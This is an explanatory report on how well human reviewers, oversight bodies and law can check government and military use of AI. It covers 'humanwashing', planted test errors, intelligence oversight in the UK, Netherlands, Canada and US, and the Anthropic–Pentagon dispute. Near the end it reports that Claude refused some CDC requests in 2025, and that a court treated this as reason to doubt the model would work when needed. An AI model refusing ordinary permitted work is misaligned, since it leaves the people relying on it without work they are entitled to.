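Ben Green, a US scholar of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. These policies depend on people being able to supervise algorithms, but the evidence suggests they often cannot. The promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote Green's conclusion that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

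Some laws give organisations a reason to add a token human reviewer. The EU's general data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The UK's data protection regulator says the reviewer's input must be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues find that many academic papers, suppliers' promotional material and the systems in use rarely make clear how to achieve this.

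Wilson and colleagues mainly criticise the phrase "human in the loop". In the remote-controlled machines that helped to popularise the idea, sensors sent information to a person, who sent commands back to the machine, forming a loop. Most decision systems have no such loop, because they just take in data and produce a decision. Wilson and colleagues call using the phrase to reassure people "humanwashing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are.

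The 2024 review found that people working with a superior AI did worse than the AI alone but much better than people without it. Inferring from this that better models may produce poorer outcomes goes too far.

A token reviewer can also end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the organisation, as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the passengers. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK defence ministry's research laboratory connect the idea with "nominal human control", in which people are present mainly to satisfy a policy and have little or no power over the result.

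Blame can fall on the operator of an automated system, as it did after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was only partly a crumple zone, because investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and could probably have prevented the crash. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

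Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An officer with 20 seconds and no independent evidence lacks at least one of these, so much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the time limit. People in that position seem to sense that they are less responsible. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. Reviewers who feel that a decision is not theirs may well check it less carefully, although the experiment did not establish that.

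Defenders of human review reply that these are design faults. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators detected automated errors, and research on what helped them. The cadets resisted over 90 per cent of the wrong advice when they could see the aircraft and had made up their own minds first. An agency could copy those conditions by having analysts record a provisional judgment before they see the software's output, though people tend to like such systems less.

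This reply is convincing for errors that a person could find in the time available, such as a wrong name or an old photograph. It is much weaker for a prediction that someone will become a terrorist, because nobody can look up the answer. Review also cannot help when events move too fast, as in the earlier example of a ship under missile attack. For such cases, Boardman and McNeish suggest setting limits beforehand on where, when and how people may use the system.

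Green and the defenders disagree less than they seem to. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before the agencies rely on that oversight, and a well-designed test would provide that evidence.

### Requirements that an agency could measure

A rule that review must be "meaningful" is hard to enforce. Most of the conditions for effective review have something countable behind them, and other industries have already tried some of the obvious measures:

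| Requirement | A possible rule | Where people have tried something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload limit | No more than 16 cases in an eight-hour shift | EU airports normally limit continuous viewing of X-ray images to 20 minutes |
| Minimum evidence | One source that the software did not use | US analysts must document their sources, but those need not be independent of the AI |
| Planted test errors | One false case in every 50, with a record of how many reviewers catch | Airport X-ray screening |
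| Rejection rate | Regular figures for each system and team | EU passenger data units, for 2018 and 2019 |
| Authority to stop | A reviewer can suspend a type of recommendation after repeated errors | Toyota lets assembly workers halt the production line |

No intelligence agency or armed force appears to have published a trial of the whole set.

Caseload limits are the easiest to check, since software can record how long each case stays open. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe a test without such a limit, in which four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Checking selectively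 is sensible for exam marks, but a targeting team could not reasonably skip the cases that look easy, because the people in the buildings under review are entitled to verification too. A caseload limit therefore means the commander must find more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

Rejection rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The reviewer in the worked example rejected 8 per cent of recommendations, but someone who rejected 8 per cent at random would have the same rate. A rate close to zero is a useful warning that reviewers may be approving everything, although it could also mean that the software makes very few errors. The rejection rate should not become a quota, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound cases.

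Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must write a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it. Requiring a short reason for approvals as well would remove that incentive to approve.

An agency can plant known errors to measure how many its reviewers miss, which rejection rates don't show. In airport screening, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they noticed. The inserted images also keep screeners alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. As software improves and its mistakes become rarer, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them.

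The planted cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who spots an obvious error, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, might still miss a phone number that now belongs to someone else. There also have to be enough cases to estimate the detection rate precisely. If reviewers catch 6 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. If they catch 60 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 24 to 37 per cent. An agency would need to pool results across a team to get that many cases.

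Planting a false name on a live watch list or a false building on a live target list would be dangerous, because someone might act on it. Software could withdraw the false entry as soon as the reviewer decides, as it does at airports, but a mistake in that step could kill people. Targeting teams should probably run these tests only in exercises.

The authority to stop the software is the hardest requirement to measure, because if nobody uses it, they may have had no need to, or junior officers may have feared for their careers. An exercise could also test this by having the software nominate three schools as targets in an hour, then observing whether anyone suspends it and how the commander reacts. If reviewers with enough time and evidence still approve most of the planted errors, the agency should stop counting their review as a safeguard and restrict what the software can recommend.

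## Independent authorisation, audit and redress

An agency that plants errors to test its reviewers both designs the test and judges the results. Outsiders cannot know whether the errors were realistic, or whether a bad result led to any changes, unless an oversight body can check directly. Some oversight bodies must approve an operation before it starts, while others inspect it as it runs or review it afterwards.

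### Before, during and after an operation

Under the UK's "double lock", if MI5 wants to intercept a suspect's calls, it must explain in a written application who the suspect is, what it hopes to learn and why a less intrusive method would not work. A minister decides whether the interception is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner then reviews that decision on the same principles that courts use to review other government decisions, testing the minister's reasoning instead of making the decision afresh. A commissioner who refuses approval must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners, for a final decision.

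In the Netherlands, a minister gives permission and a committee of three, the TIB, rules on whether it is lawful. At least two members must be experienced judges, which leaves room for a technical expert. If the TIB refuses, the intelligence services cannot go ahead, though they can submit a better application. The 2017 law that created the TIB extended this procedure to some data analysis, such as software that searches metadata from bulk interception to identify people.

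Prior approval can prevent an unlawful operation, but judicial commissioners are approving only a plan. They can read MI5's description of its matching software, but they can't see the matches it will make later. If a manager lowers the software's threshold for a match after approval, the commissioners may never find out.

Another Dutch body, the CTIVD, can see such changes because its inspectors have direct access to the services' systems. For most of its history it could only make recommendations. A temporary law in force since July 2024 gave it more power over investigations of states that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands. Hackers often move from one server to another, and the services used to need fresh approval to follow them. The services can now follow them first and then tell the CTIVD, which can order the services to stop and delete the data. The minister can appeal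 to the country's highest administrative court.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) mostly reviews activities after they have taken place, and its findings do not bind the government. It can examine the national security work of any federal department, so it can follow a file from the intelligence service that wrote it to the border officer who used it.

| Body | What it sees | When | Can it stop an operation? |
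|---|---|---|---|
| UK judicial commissioners | The agency's application and the minister's decision | Before | Yes |
| Dutch TIB | The application and the minister's permission | Before | Yes |
| Dutch CTIVD | The services' systems, files and logs | During and after | In some cases, mainly under the 2024 law |
| Canada's NSIRA | Almost any federal national security record, except cabinet secrets | Mostly after | No |
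| US inspectors general | The records and staff of their own agency | During and after | No, they report to the agency's head and Congress |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament | Evidence from the agencies, some of which ministers can withhold | Mostly after | No |

Review after the fact is the best way to measure errors. Suppose an agency's software merged 40,000 pairs of records last year. An auditor picks 200 at random, spends half an hour on each and finds that 14 joined two different people. The true error rate is then probably between 4 and 11 per cent, or 1,700 to 4,600 wrong matches. The audit takes 100 hours, and a judge reading applications one at a time could not discover the error rate. However, someone may already have acted on a wrong match before the audit finds it.

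Review can also change the law. Bozhinovski, Chambart and colleagues, in *Intelligence Oversight in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, recall that American investigators discovered in 1975 that the CIA had spied on Vietnam War protesters at home and that the FBI had harassed civil rights activists. By then the operations had been going on for years, and Congress responded with tighter controls.

### What an auditor of an AI system needs

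An auditor who can enter any building and open any file may still be unable to tell whether a model works. To do that, the auditor also needs:

- **An inventory of systems.** Nobody can inspect a program they have not heard of. When Horsley reviewed the New Zealand agencies, they were still building a central register.
- **Records of purpose and data.** If an agency approved a model for translation and analysts now use it to guess people's loyalties, the auditor needs the original approval to notice. The training data may also reveal a mistake like the one an Israeli officer described, when civil defence workers ended up among the examples of militants.
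- **Test results.** These should include error rates for different groups of people and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught.
- **Logs of prompts and outputs.** The log already described for LLM searches would also serve an auditor, provided that logs for scoring software record the threshold in force at the time.
- **Access to the supplier's model.** The auditor should be able to run new test cases on the version the agency uses, since a supplier's own tests may cover different tasks.
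- **Technical staff.** Someone has to write the test cases and understand the results.

Auditors can be given access to a model without a copy of its code. An auditor could learn most of what matters about Marsh's case by giving the software 500 pairs of records, including 50 with reissued phone numbers, and counting the wrong matches.

### Published reviews of AI and automated tools

Only a few reviews of this kind are public. In November 2025, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, which examines how the FBI searches social media, commercial databases and other open sources in counterterrorism work. Swift and Dinzeo (2025), in *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*, report that Clearview AI, which makes facial recognition software, had become one of the bureau's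 key tools.

The board's staff found that the FBI restricts access to the more intrusive tools and does not buy continuous or real-time location data from phone or internet companies. At the board's request, the bureau released large parts of its internal policies for what the staff believed was the first time. But it withheld some of the information about Clearview and two other tools, ZeroFox and Babel Street, from the public, and only the White House, Congress and government agencies received it. Several policies were too new for the staff to evaluate how well they worked. The report gives the public a good account of the FBI's rules but little evidence on whether agents follow them.

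NSIRA examined a system's effects more directly when it reviewed how Canada's border agency screens air passengers. It found that the agency could not always justify the indicators it used to select passengers, which created a risk of discrimination. In 2022 the CTIVD examined automated tools that Dutch services used to search open sources, and concluded that the law lacked adequate safeguards for such intrusive searches. Both bodies needed to see how officials used the tools, which outsiders could not have learned from the legislation.

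### How oversight fails

Overseers depend heavily on what agencies tell them. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the UK court that hears complaints about surveillance, found that MI5 had for years kept intercepted data without following the legal rules on storing and deleting it. MI5 knew about serious problems well before it reported them to the commissioners in 2019. By then, commissioners had approved warrants through the double lock, as Parliament intended, but on the mistaken understanding that the safeguards worked.

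Internal reporting has the same weakness. Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), found that the FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules on assessments, which are the bureau's preliminary inquiries. The FBI acknowledged that this probably undercounts breaches but had not examined whether other tools could find them. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office, but only about every four years.

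Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from a court. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EPIC sued in November to obtain the surveillance court's March opinion on Section 702. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. The missed deadline supports part of that charge, but nobody can properly judge the alleged misconduct without reading the opinion.

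*Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization*, a 2024 briefing from DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, warns that secrecy can leave oversight "almost entirely dependent on the good will of the intelligence services". It adds that companies can treat their AI as a trade secret, and that overseers get less support than the services to keep up with technology. If an oversight office has two engineers and each needs six weeks to test a system, the office can test about 16 systems a year. If the agency it oversees retrains 60 models a year, the agency will replace many of them before the office can test them.

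More money would help with that, but it would not protect overseers from the government they oversee. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. That same year, the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, a department whose intelligence work the committee examines.

### The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

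Congress set up the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission and gave it its current form in 2007. The board should have five members from both parties, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. They and their staff can read classified files, but the board can only advise and report, and its reviews must concern counterterrorism.

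In 2024 the board began to examine AI's role in counterterrorism, requesting written submissions and holding a public forum in July. EPIC (2024) urged the board to investigate how agencies develop, buy and use every kind of AI system, not just those meant to replace or copy human behaviour. PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* listed no general report on AI as of the end of November 2026.

The board had four members when Trump returned to office. On 21 January 2025, the White House emailed its Democratic members asking them to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten did not resign, and the White House dismissed them (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had already planned to leave. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members for a quorum.

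LeBlanc and Felten sued over their dismissals. The law did not specify whether the president could remove members without a good reason. The 2004 version had placed the board inside the White House and let the president dismiss members at will, but Congress dropped that arrangement in 2007. The government argued that the president can remove officials unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the board to reinstate both men. The Record quotes Walton's concern about a board beholden to the people it is supposed to oversee.

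In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended the reinstatement while it considered the case. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the court later paused the appeal to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to dismiss members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

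LeBlanc and Felten could still argue that their board is different because it advises rather than enforces. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court on 13 November to protect the board. Four days later, a panel of the court considered removals at two small boards in light of the Supreme Court's decision, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

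Without a quorum, the board cannot open or close projects, though its staff can continue work that members have already approved. A policy adopted by the full board in October 2024 also lets staff publish reports as long as one member remains. Williams argued that this put the board in a stronger position than in earlier periods without a quorum, and the record partly supports that. In *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025), LeBlanc described what the board could not do without a quorum, and his concerns included the renewal of Section 702. The staff nevertheless published a report on Section 702 in April 2026, as well as the one on the FBI's open-source tools.

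But no board with a quorum voted on either report. The board also no longer has any Democratic members, who could previously publish their disagreements, as LeBlanc did over its 2020 work on XKEYSCORE, an NSA search tool. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes an ACLU lawyer as saying that the Section 702 report "should not be taken seriously". That is too dismissive, because staff with access to classified files can establish facts that outsiders cannot. The report's compliance figures deserve more weight than its overall judgments, which no member with different views could challenge.

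The limit on new projects matters most for AI. The open-source review was published almost nine years after its approval in January 2017. The staff could describe the FBI's current tools because the project was still open, but they cannot start a new project on LLMs in Section 702 databases. They can examine that subject only if an existing project covers it.

In a notice above its list of reports, the board also declares that any part of its older work is "inoperative and discontinued" if it conflicts with an executive order issued since 20 January 2025. The orders named in the notice concern diversity programmes and gender, but the wording covers every executive order since that date, so a future order on surveillance could lead the board to disown its own findings on the subject.

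After *Trump v. Slaughter*, stronger limits on removing members may not protect an oversight board. Congress could instead give more oversight work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head the president cannot dismiss. GAO would need engineers and a clear right to see classified systems, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

### Complaints from people who were never told

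Most people under surveillance never find out, so they have little reason to complain and no evidence if they do. American courts can dismiss a case for lack of that evidence without deciding whether the surveillance was lawful. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to.

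The UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal does not require complainants to prove that they were under surveillance. Someone who keeps being questioned at airports and suspects that MI5 has a file on them can complain for free, without a lawyer. The tribunal can make the agencies search their records and disclose what they find to it, and it can examine secret material in private. When a case raises a general legal question, the tribunal often holds a public hearing on "assumed facts", in which both sides argue about whether the surveillance would be lawful if it had happened.

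If the tribunal upholds Marsh's complaint, it can order compensation, cancel a warrant or have the records destroyed. Otherwise, it usually tells him only that it has made "no determination" in his favour. That could mean MI5 has no file on him, or has one and acted lawfully. Marsh would learn nothing about the reissued phone number unless the tribunal found that the mistake made MI5's actions unlawful.

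The UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal receives hundreds of complaints a year and upholds very few. It first ruled against the intelligence agencies in February 2015, almost 15 years after it opened, in a case about data from the NSA. That June it found that GCHQ had kept an organisation's emails for too long, and named an Egyptian rights group as the victim. About a week later it corrected this, saying the emails belonged to Amnesty International. Amnesty would probably never have known that GCHQ had kept its emails if the tribunal had not had access to secret records.

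The result still depends on the agencies' honesty and on how they search. In 2025 MI5 apologised for giving false evidence to courts, including the tribunal, about whether it had disclosed an agent's role to the BBC. AI makes searching harder, because if Ruth Keller could complain to a similar tribunal about the Chicago protest search, the agency would have to check the model's saved answers as well as the analysts' queries.

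Telling people afterwards that they had been under surveillance would give them a reason to complain. Five years after they finish using certain powers, the Dutch intelligence services are required by law to consider whether they can notify the target. They can stay silent if notice would reveal a source or a current method. The European Court of Human Rights does not require notice if people can complain to an independent body without proving that surveillance took place, as they can in the UK.

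Notifying everyone whose records a model has scanned would be much less useful. If MI5 searched a million people's travel records after a bomb warning, writing to all of them would cause alarm without telling them much. A better rule would require the agency to notify the people it singled out, for example by questioning them or putting them on a watch list, once it was safe to tell them.

A person who knows there is a case against them may still be unable to answer secret evidence. In some British courts, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can represent them in the closed part of a hearing. Marsh's advocate could ask MI5 when the current phone contract began, but could not simply ask Marsh whether he had changed his number, because an advocate who has seen the secret material usually needs permission to speak to the client about the case. The House of Lords ruled in 2009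 that people facing control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the case against them to give their lawyers effective instructions. Telling Marsh the last three digits of the number might be enough.

The tribunal's own lawyer can raise arguments a complainant might have made but does not represent the complainant. A special advocate's only job would be to argue Marsh's side. The board's report on the US terrorist watch list describes a similar problem, since people who contest their listing cannot see the classified information behind it.

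Biden's 2022 executive order gave people in approved foreign countries, including Europeans, a way to complain about US signals intelligence that Americans do not have. The procedure ends at a special review court, where an advocate argues on the complainant's behalf, but the final answer does not reveal whether any surveillance took place.

### Delay and leaks

Agencies worry that an attack could happen while they wait for a judge. British law therefore lets a minister issue some warrants immediately in urgent cases. A commissioner must then decide by the end of the third working day after issue, so a warrant issued on a Friday could run until Wednesday. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what it has collected. In the United States, the attorney general can approve emergency surveillance and has seven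 days to apply to the surveillance court.

These procedures greatly weaken the argument that prior approval prevents agencies from responding to emergencies, but they also weaken the protection that prior approval provides. In the Birmingham example, MI5 could get an urgent warrant for the travel records and finish searching them within the 48 hours, before a commissioner ruled. The commissioner's power to order deletion would then matter more than the power to refuse approval.

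The best public evidence of harm from delay comes from the Netherlands, and it concerns long investigations more than emergencies. The Dutch audit office found in 2021 that the 2017 law had strained the intelligence services' ability to operate, partly because the government had not worked out beforehand what the law would require of them. The services also complained that they lost track of hackers while preparing new applications, which led to the 2024 law. This evidence supports moving some technical checks from the approval stage to inspection during an operation, as the Dutch did, but it does not show that judges are slow to decide.

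Waiting for a politician's approval can also cause delay. To intercept the communications of a member of Parliament, British agencies need the prime minister's approval in addition to the usual two approvals. After Boris Johnson spent several days in hospital with Covid in 2020, officials worried about what would happen if a prime minister could not act. In 2024 Parliament amended the law to let other senior ministers stand in, which solved the problem without removing the check.

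The agencies also worry that any outsider who reads a secret file could leak it, and a supplier's model or a log of analysts' questions would interest a hostile state. The best-known leaks of recent years came from insiders such as Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who posted Pentagon documents online. This is only weak evidence that overseers are safer, because far fewer of them have access. Oversight bodies can reduce the risk by examining files on the agency's premises and taking away only their notes.

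Better figures on delay would be easy to produce. Commissioners could publish the median time between receiving an application and deciding it, with separate figures for urgent cases, and agencies could publish how long they took to prepare applications. If an application took nine days to prepare and one to approve, removing the judge would save at most one of the ten days.

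## Exemptions from AI law, executive rules and supplier contracts

Oversight bodies can enforce only the rules that apply to an agency, and the main AI laws exempt most intelligence and military work. The US government filled part of this gap with internal rules, which a later president withdrew. One American supplier insisted on limits in its contract, and the Pentagon stopped doing business with it.

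### What general AI laws leave out

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as building a facial recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, which include many in policing. Article 2(3) restricts the Act's reach in three ways:

- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of organisation does the work for them.
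- It does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
- It does not apply to systems kept off the EU market if people in the EU use only the output, and only for those purposes.

The first of these protects private contractors as well as agencies. Governments lost a similar argument in 2020, when the CJEU held, in a case against the UK, that EU privacy law applied to phone companies required to give data to intelligence agencies. A company that analyses such data for an agency now has a much stronger claim to be exempt, at least from the AI Act.

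The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. This condition adds little for countries such as the UK and Germany, because human rights treaties already bind them.

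The UK has no general AI law, so its exemptions come from older, general laws. Privacy International found that the intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, equality and human rights law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps.

The data protection exemption is the broadest. The Data Protection Act 2018 gives people some protection against significant decisions that an intelligence agency makes by automated means alone. The agency can set this protection aside if national security requires it, and a certificate signed by a minister counts as conclusive evidence that it does. People affected by the certificate can appeal to a tribunal, but they first have to find out that an agency is using their data.

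The Equality Act 2010 allows otherwise unlawful discrimination if it is a proportionate way to protect national security. The intelligence agencies, including MI5, are also exempt from the duty that requires other public bodies to consider how their work affects different groups. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

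The agencies are still subject to human rights law. MI5, for example, must obey the Human Rights Act, and a court can rule against it if it doesn't. But many of the rights, including privacy, allow proportionate interference for national security, and judges usually give ministers wide latitude to decide what security requires.

### A tool shared by police and an intelligence service

Suppose a company makes face-matching software that both the police and the domestic intelligence service of an EU country want to use. The AI Act's preamble explains how the exemption should work when a system has more than one purpose:

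| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company builds the software only for the intelligence service | No |
| The company sells the same version to both | Yes for the company and the police, but the intelligence service's own use remains exempt |
| The police borrow the intelligence service's version to find a burglar | Yes, and the police must make sure that the software complies |
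| The intelligence service runs a search and gives the police a name | Not to the search, and probably not to the name |

The last case is the hardest. If the police ran the search themselves, two trained people would normally have to confirm the match before anyone acted on it, but the intelligence service has no such duty under the Act. A detective who receives the name may not know what threshold the service used or whether anyone compared the two faces.

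Terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security, so officials often have some choice about which body runs a search. The CJEU has held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. But someone would have to know about the search and challenge it to use that ruling.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets a minister designate joint work between the police and an intelligence agency, so that the agencies' data protection rules also cover the police for that work. A joint team can work much more easily under one set of rules. But the change does not reduce mistakes by the team's AI software, and the police can still arrest people because of them.

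A better rule would depend on how the result is used. If the police are going to question or arrest someone because of a match, the match should meet police standards, whoever ran the search. The intelligence service could have a second person confirm the match without revealing its methods.

### The case for exemptions

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had limited power to regulate it. According to the AI Act's preamble, public international law is also a more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. The Act's ordinary regulators supervise products on the market, and few of them are allowed to read classified files. If an agency had to register its systems, a hostile state that broke into the register would learn what the agency could detect.

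Defenders of the exemptions can also point out that agencies already work under special laws, some stricter than the AI Act. MI5 needs approval from a minister and a judge to intercept a suspect's calls, and the Act requires no comparable approval for most high-risk systems.

This defence works only where the special law covers the same risk. A British interception warrant controls whose calls MI5 may collect, but it does not generally require MI5 to measure how often its software attaches the wrong name to a voice. The AI Act's rules on accuracy and testing address that kind of risk. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold test results from the public, but not to skip the tests, since an agency can run them in secret.

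During the negotiations over the Act, digital rights groups asked for exemptions that governments would have to justify case by case. Justifying each exemption would take more work, and governments would probably still claim one for most of their sensitive systems. It would be simpler to keep the exemption from publication and outside registration, but require agencies to test their systems and show the results to a cleared oversight body.

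### The US framework of 2024 and its withdrawal

In October 2024, President Biden's administration published a framework for AI in national security, covering systems that general AI policy left out. The framework prohibited some uses and set conditions for others labeled "high-impact".

Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. A person also had to remain in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

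A use of AI could count as high-impact if its output was a main basis for a decision that put people's rights or safety at significant risk. One example was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when the result could affect their liberty, job or immigration status. The software that ranked Daniel Marsh as a suspect would probably have counted. In that case, the agency would have had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, look for bias and train the people using it. Its chief AI officer could waive these requirements for up to a year.

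Some of the prohibitions were narrower than they looked. The ban on "unlawfully" burdening free speech covered only conduct that was already illegal. An official could avoid the ban on tracking people "solely" for exercising free speech by citing a second reason, such as a protester's phone call to a foreign embassy. The testing requirements were more useful because few other rules addressed testing.

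The framework no longer applies. In July 2026, Patel described it as rescinded, with a replacement still to come. It is unconfirmed whether the Trump administration has since adopted one. Patel also thought the old framework had failed to address how LLMs undermine the rules on keeping data, masking names and running searches.

The Pentagon's most important new rule is a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued on 9 January 2026. In it, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and in one heading he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

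A contract that permits any lawful use gives the government more freedom each time it withdraws one of its own rules. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier could have objected if the Pentagon used its model to estimate civilian deaths without testing it first. Now that the framework is gone, a supplier with an "any lawful use" contract would have to argue that the practice broke the law of armed conflict, which requires feasible precautions but sets no testing standard for software.

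Officials can write executive rules in months, include classified details and revise them when the technology changes. Congress has taken much longer, and the Senate committee's framework on military AI is still not law. But a president can cancel an executive rule without a vote, and the officials it restrains work for that president. Congress could put the prohibitions and the duty to test into a statute and leave the technical standards to agencies, which would keep most of the flexibility.

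### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest public account of how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

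Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could select and attack a target without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, the company said AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

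Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

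Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Claude was reportedly still part of Maven when the war with Iran began a day later.

On 2 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that there were two, under different laws. On 4 March Michael told Amodei by email that "we are very close here". No deal followed, and the company sued in California and Washington on 9 March.

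### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

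| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| The risk that the law covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | The government should have given it before acting | The Pentagon gave it promptly, with a fair chance to respond |
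| Result | The designation, the president's ban and the contractor boycott were all unlawful | The designation was lawful |

The two federal laws are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement. Lin held that the law in her case was aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The law before the appeals court does not mention an adversary, so the majority could more easily find that a supplier with no hostile intent could still be a risk.

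The courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The majority in Washington thought these refusals and the dispute over the operation gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

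Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government dropped this claim after the company showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The remaining claim was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model and that its concern was whether it could trust the company.

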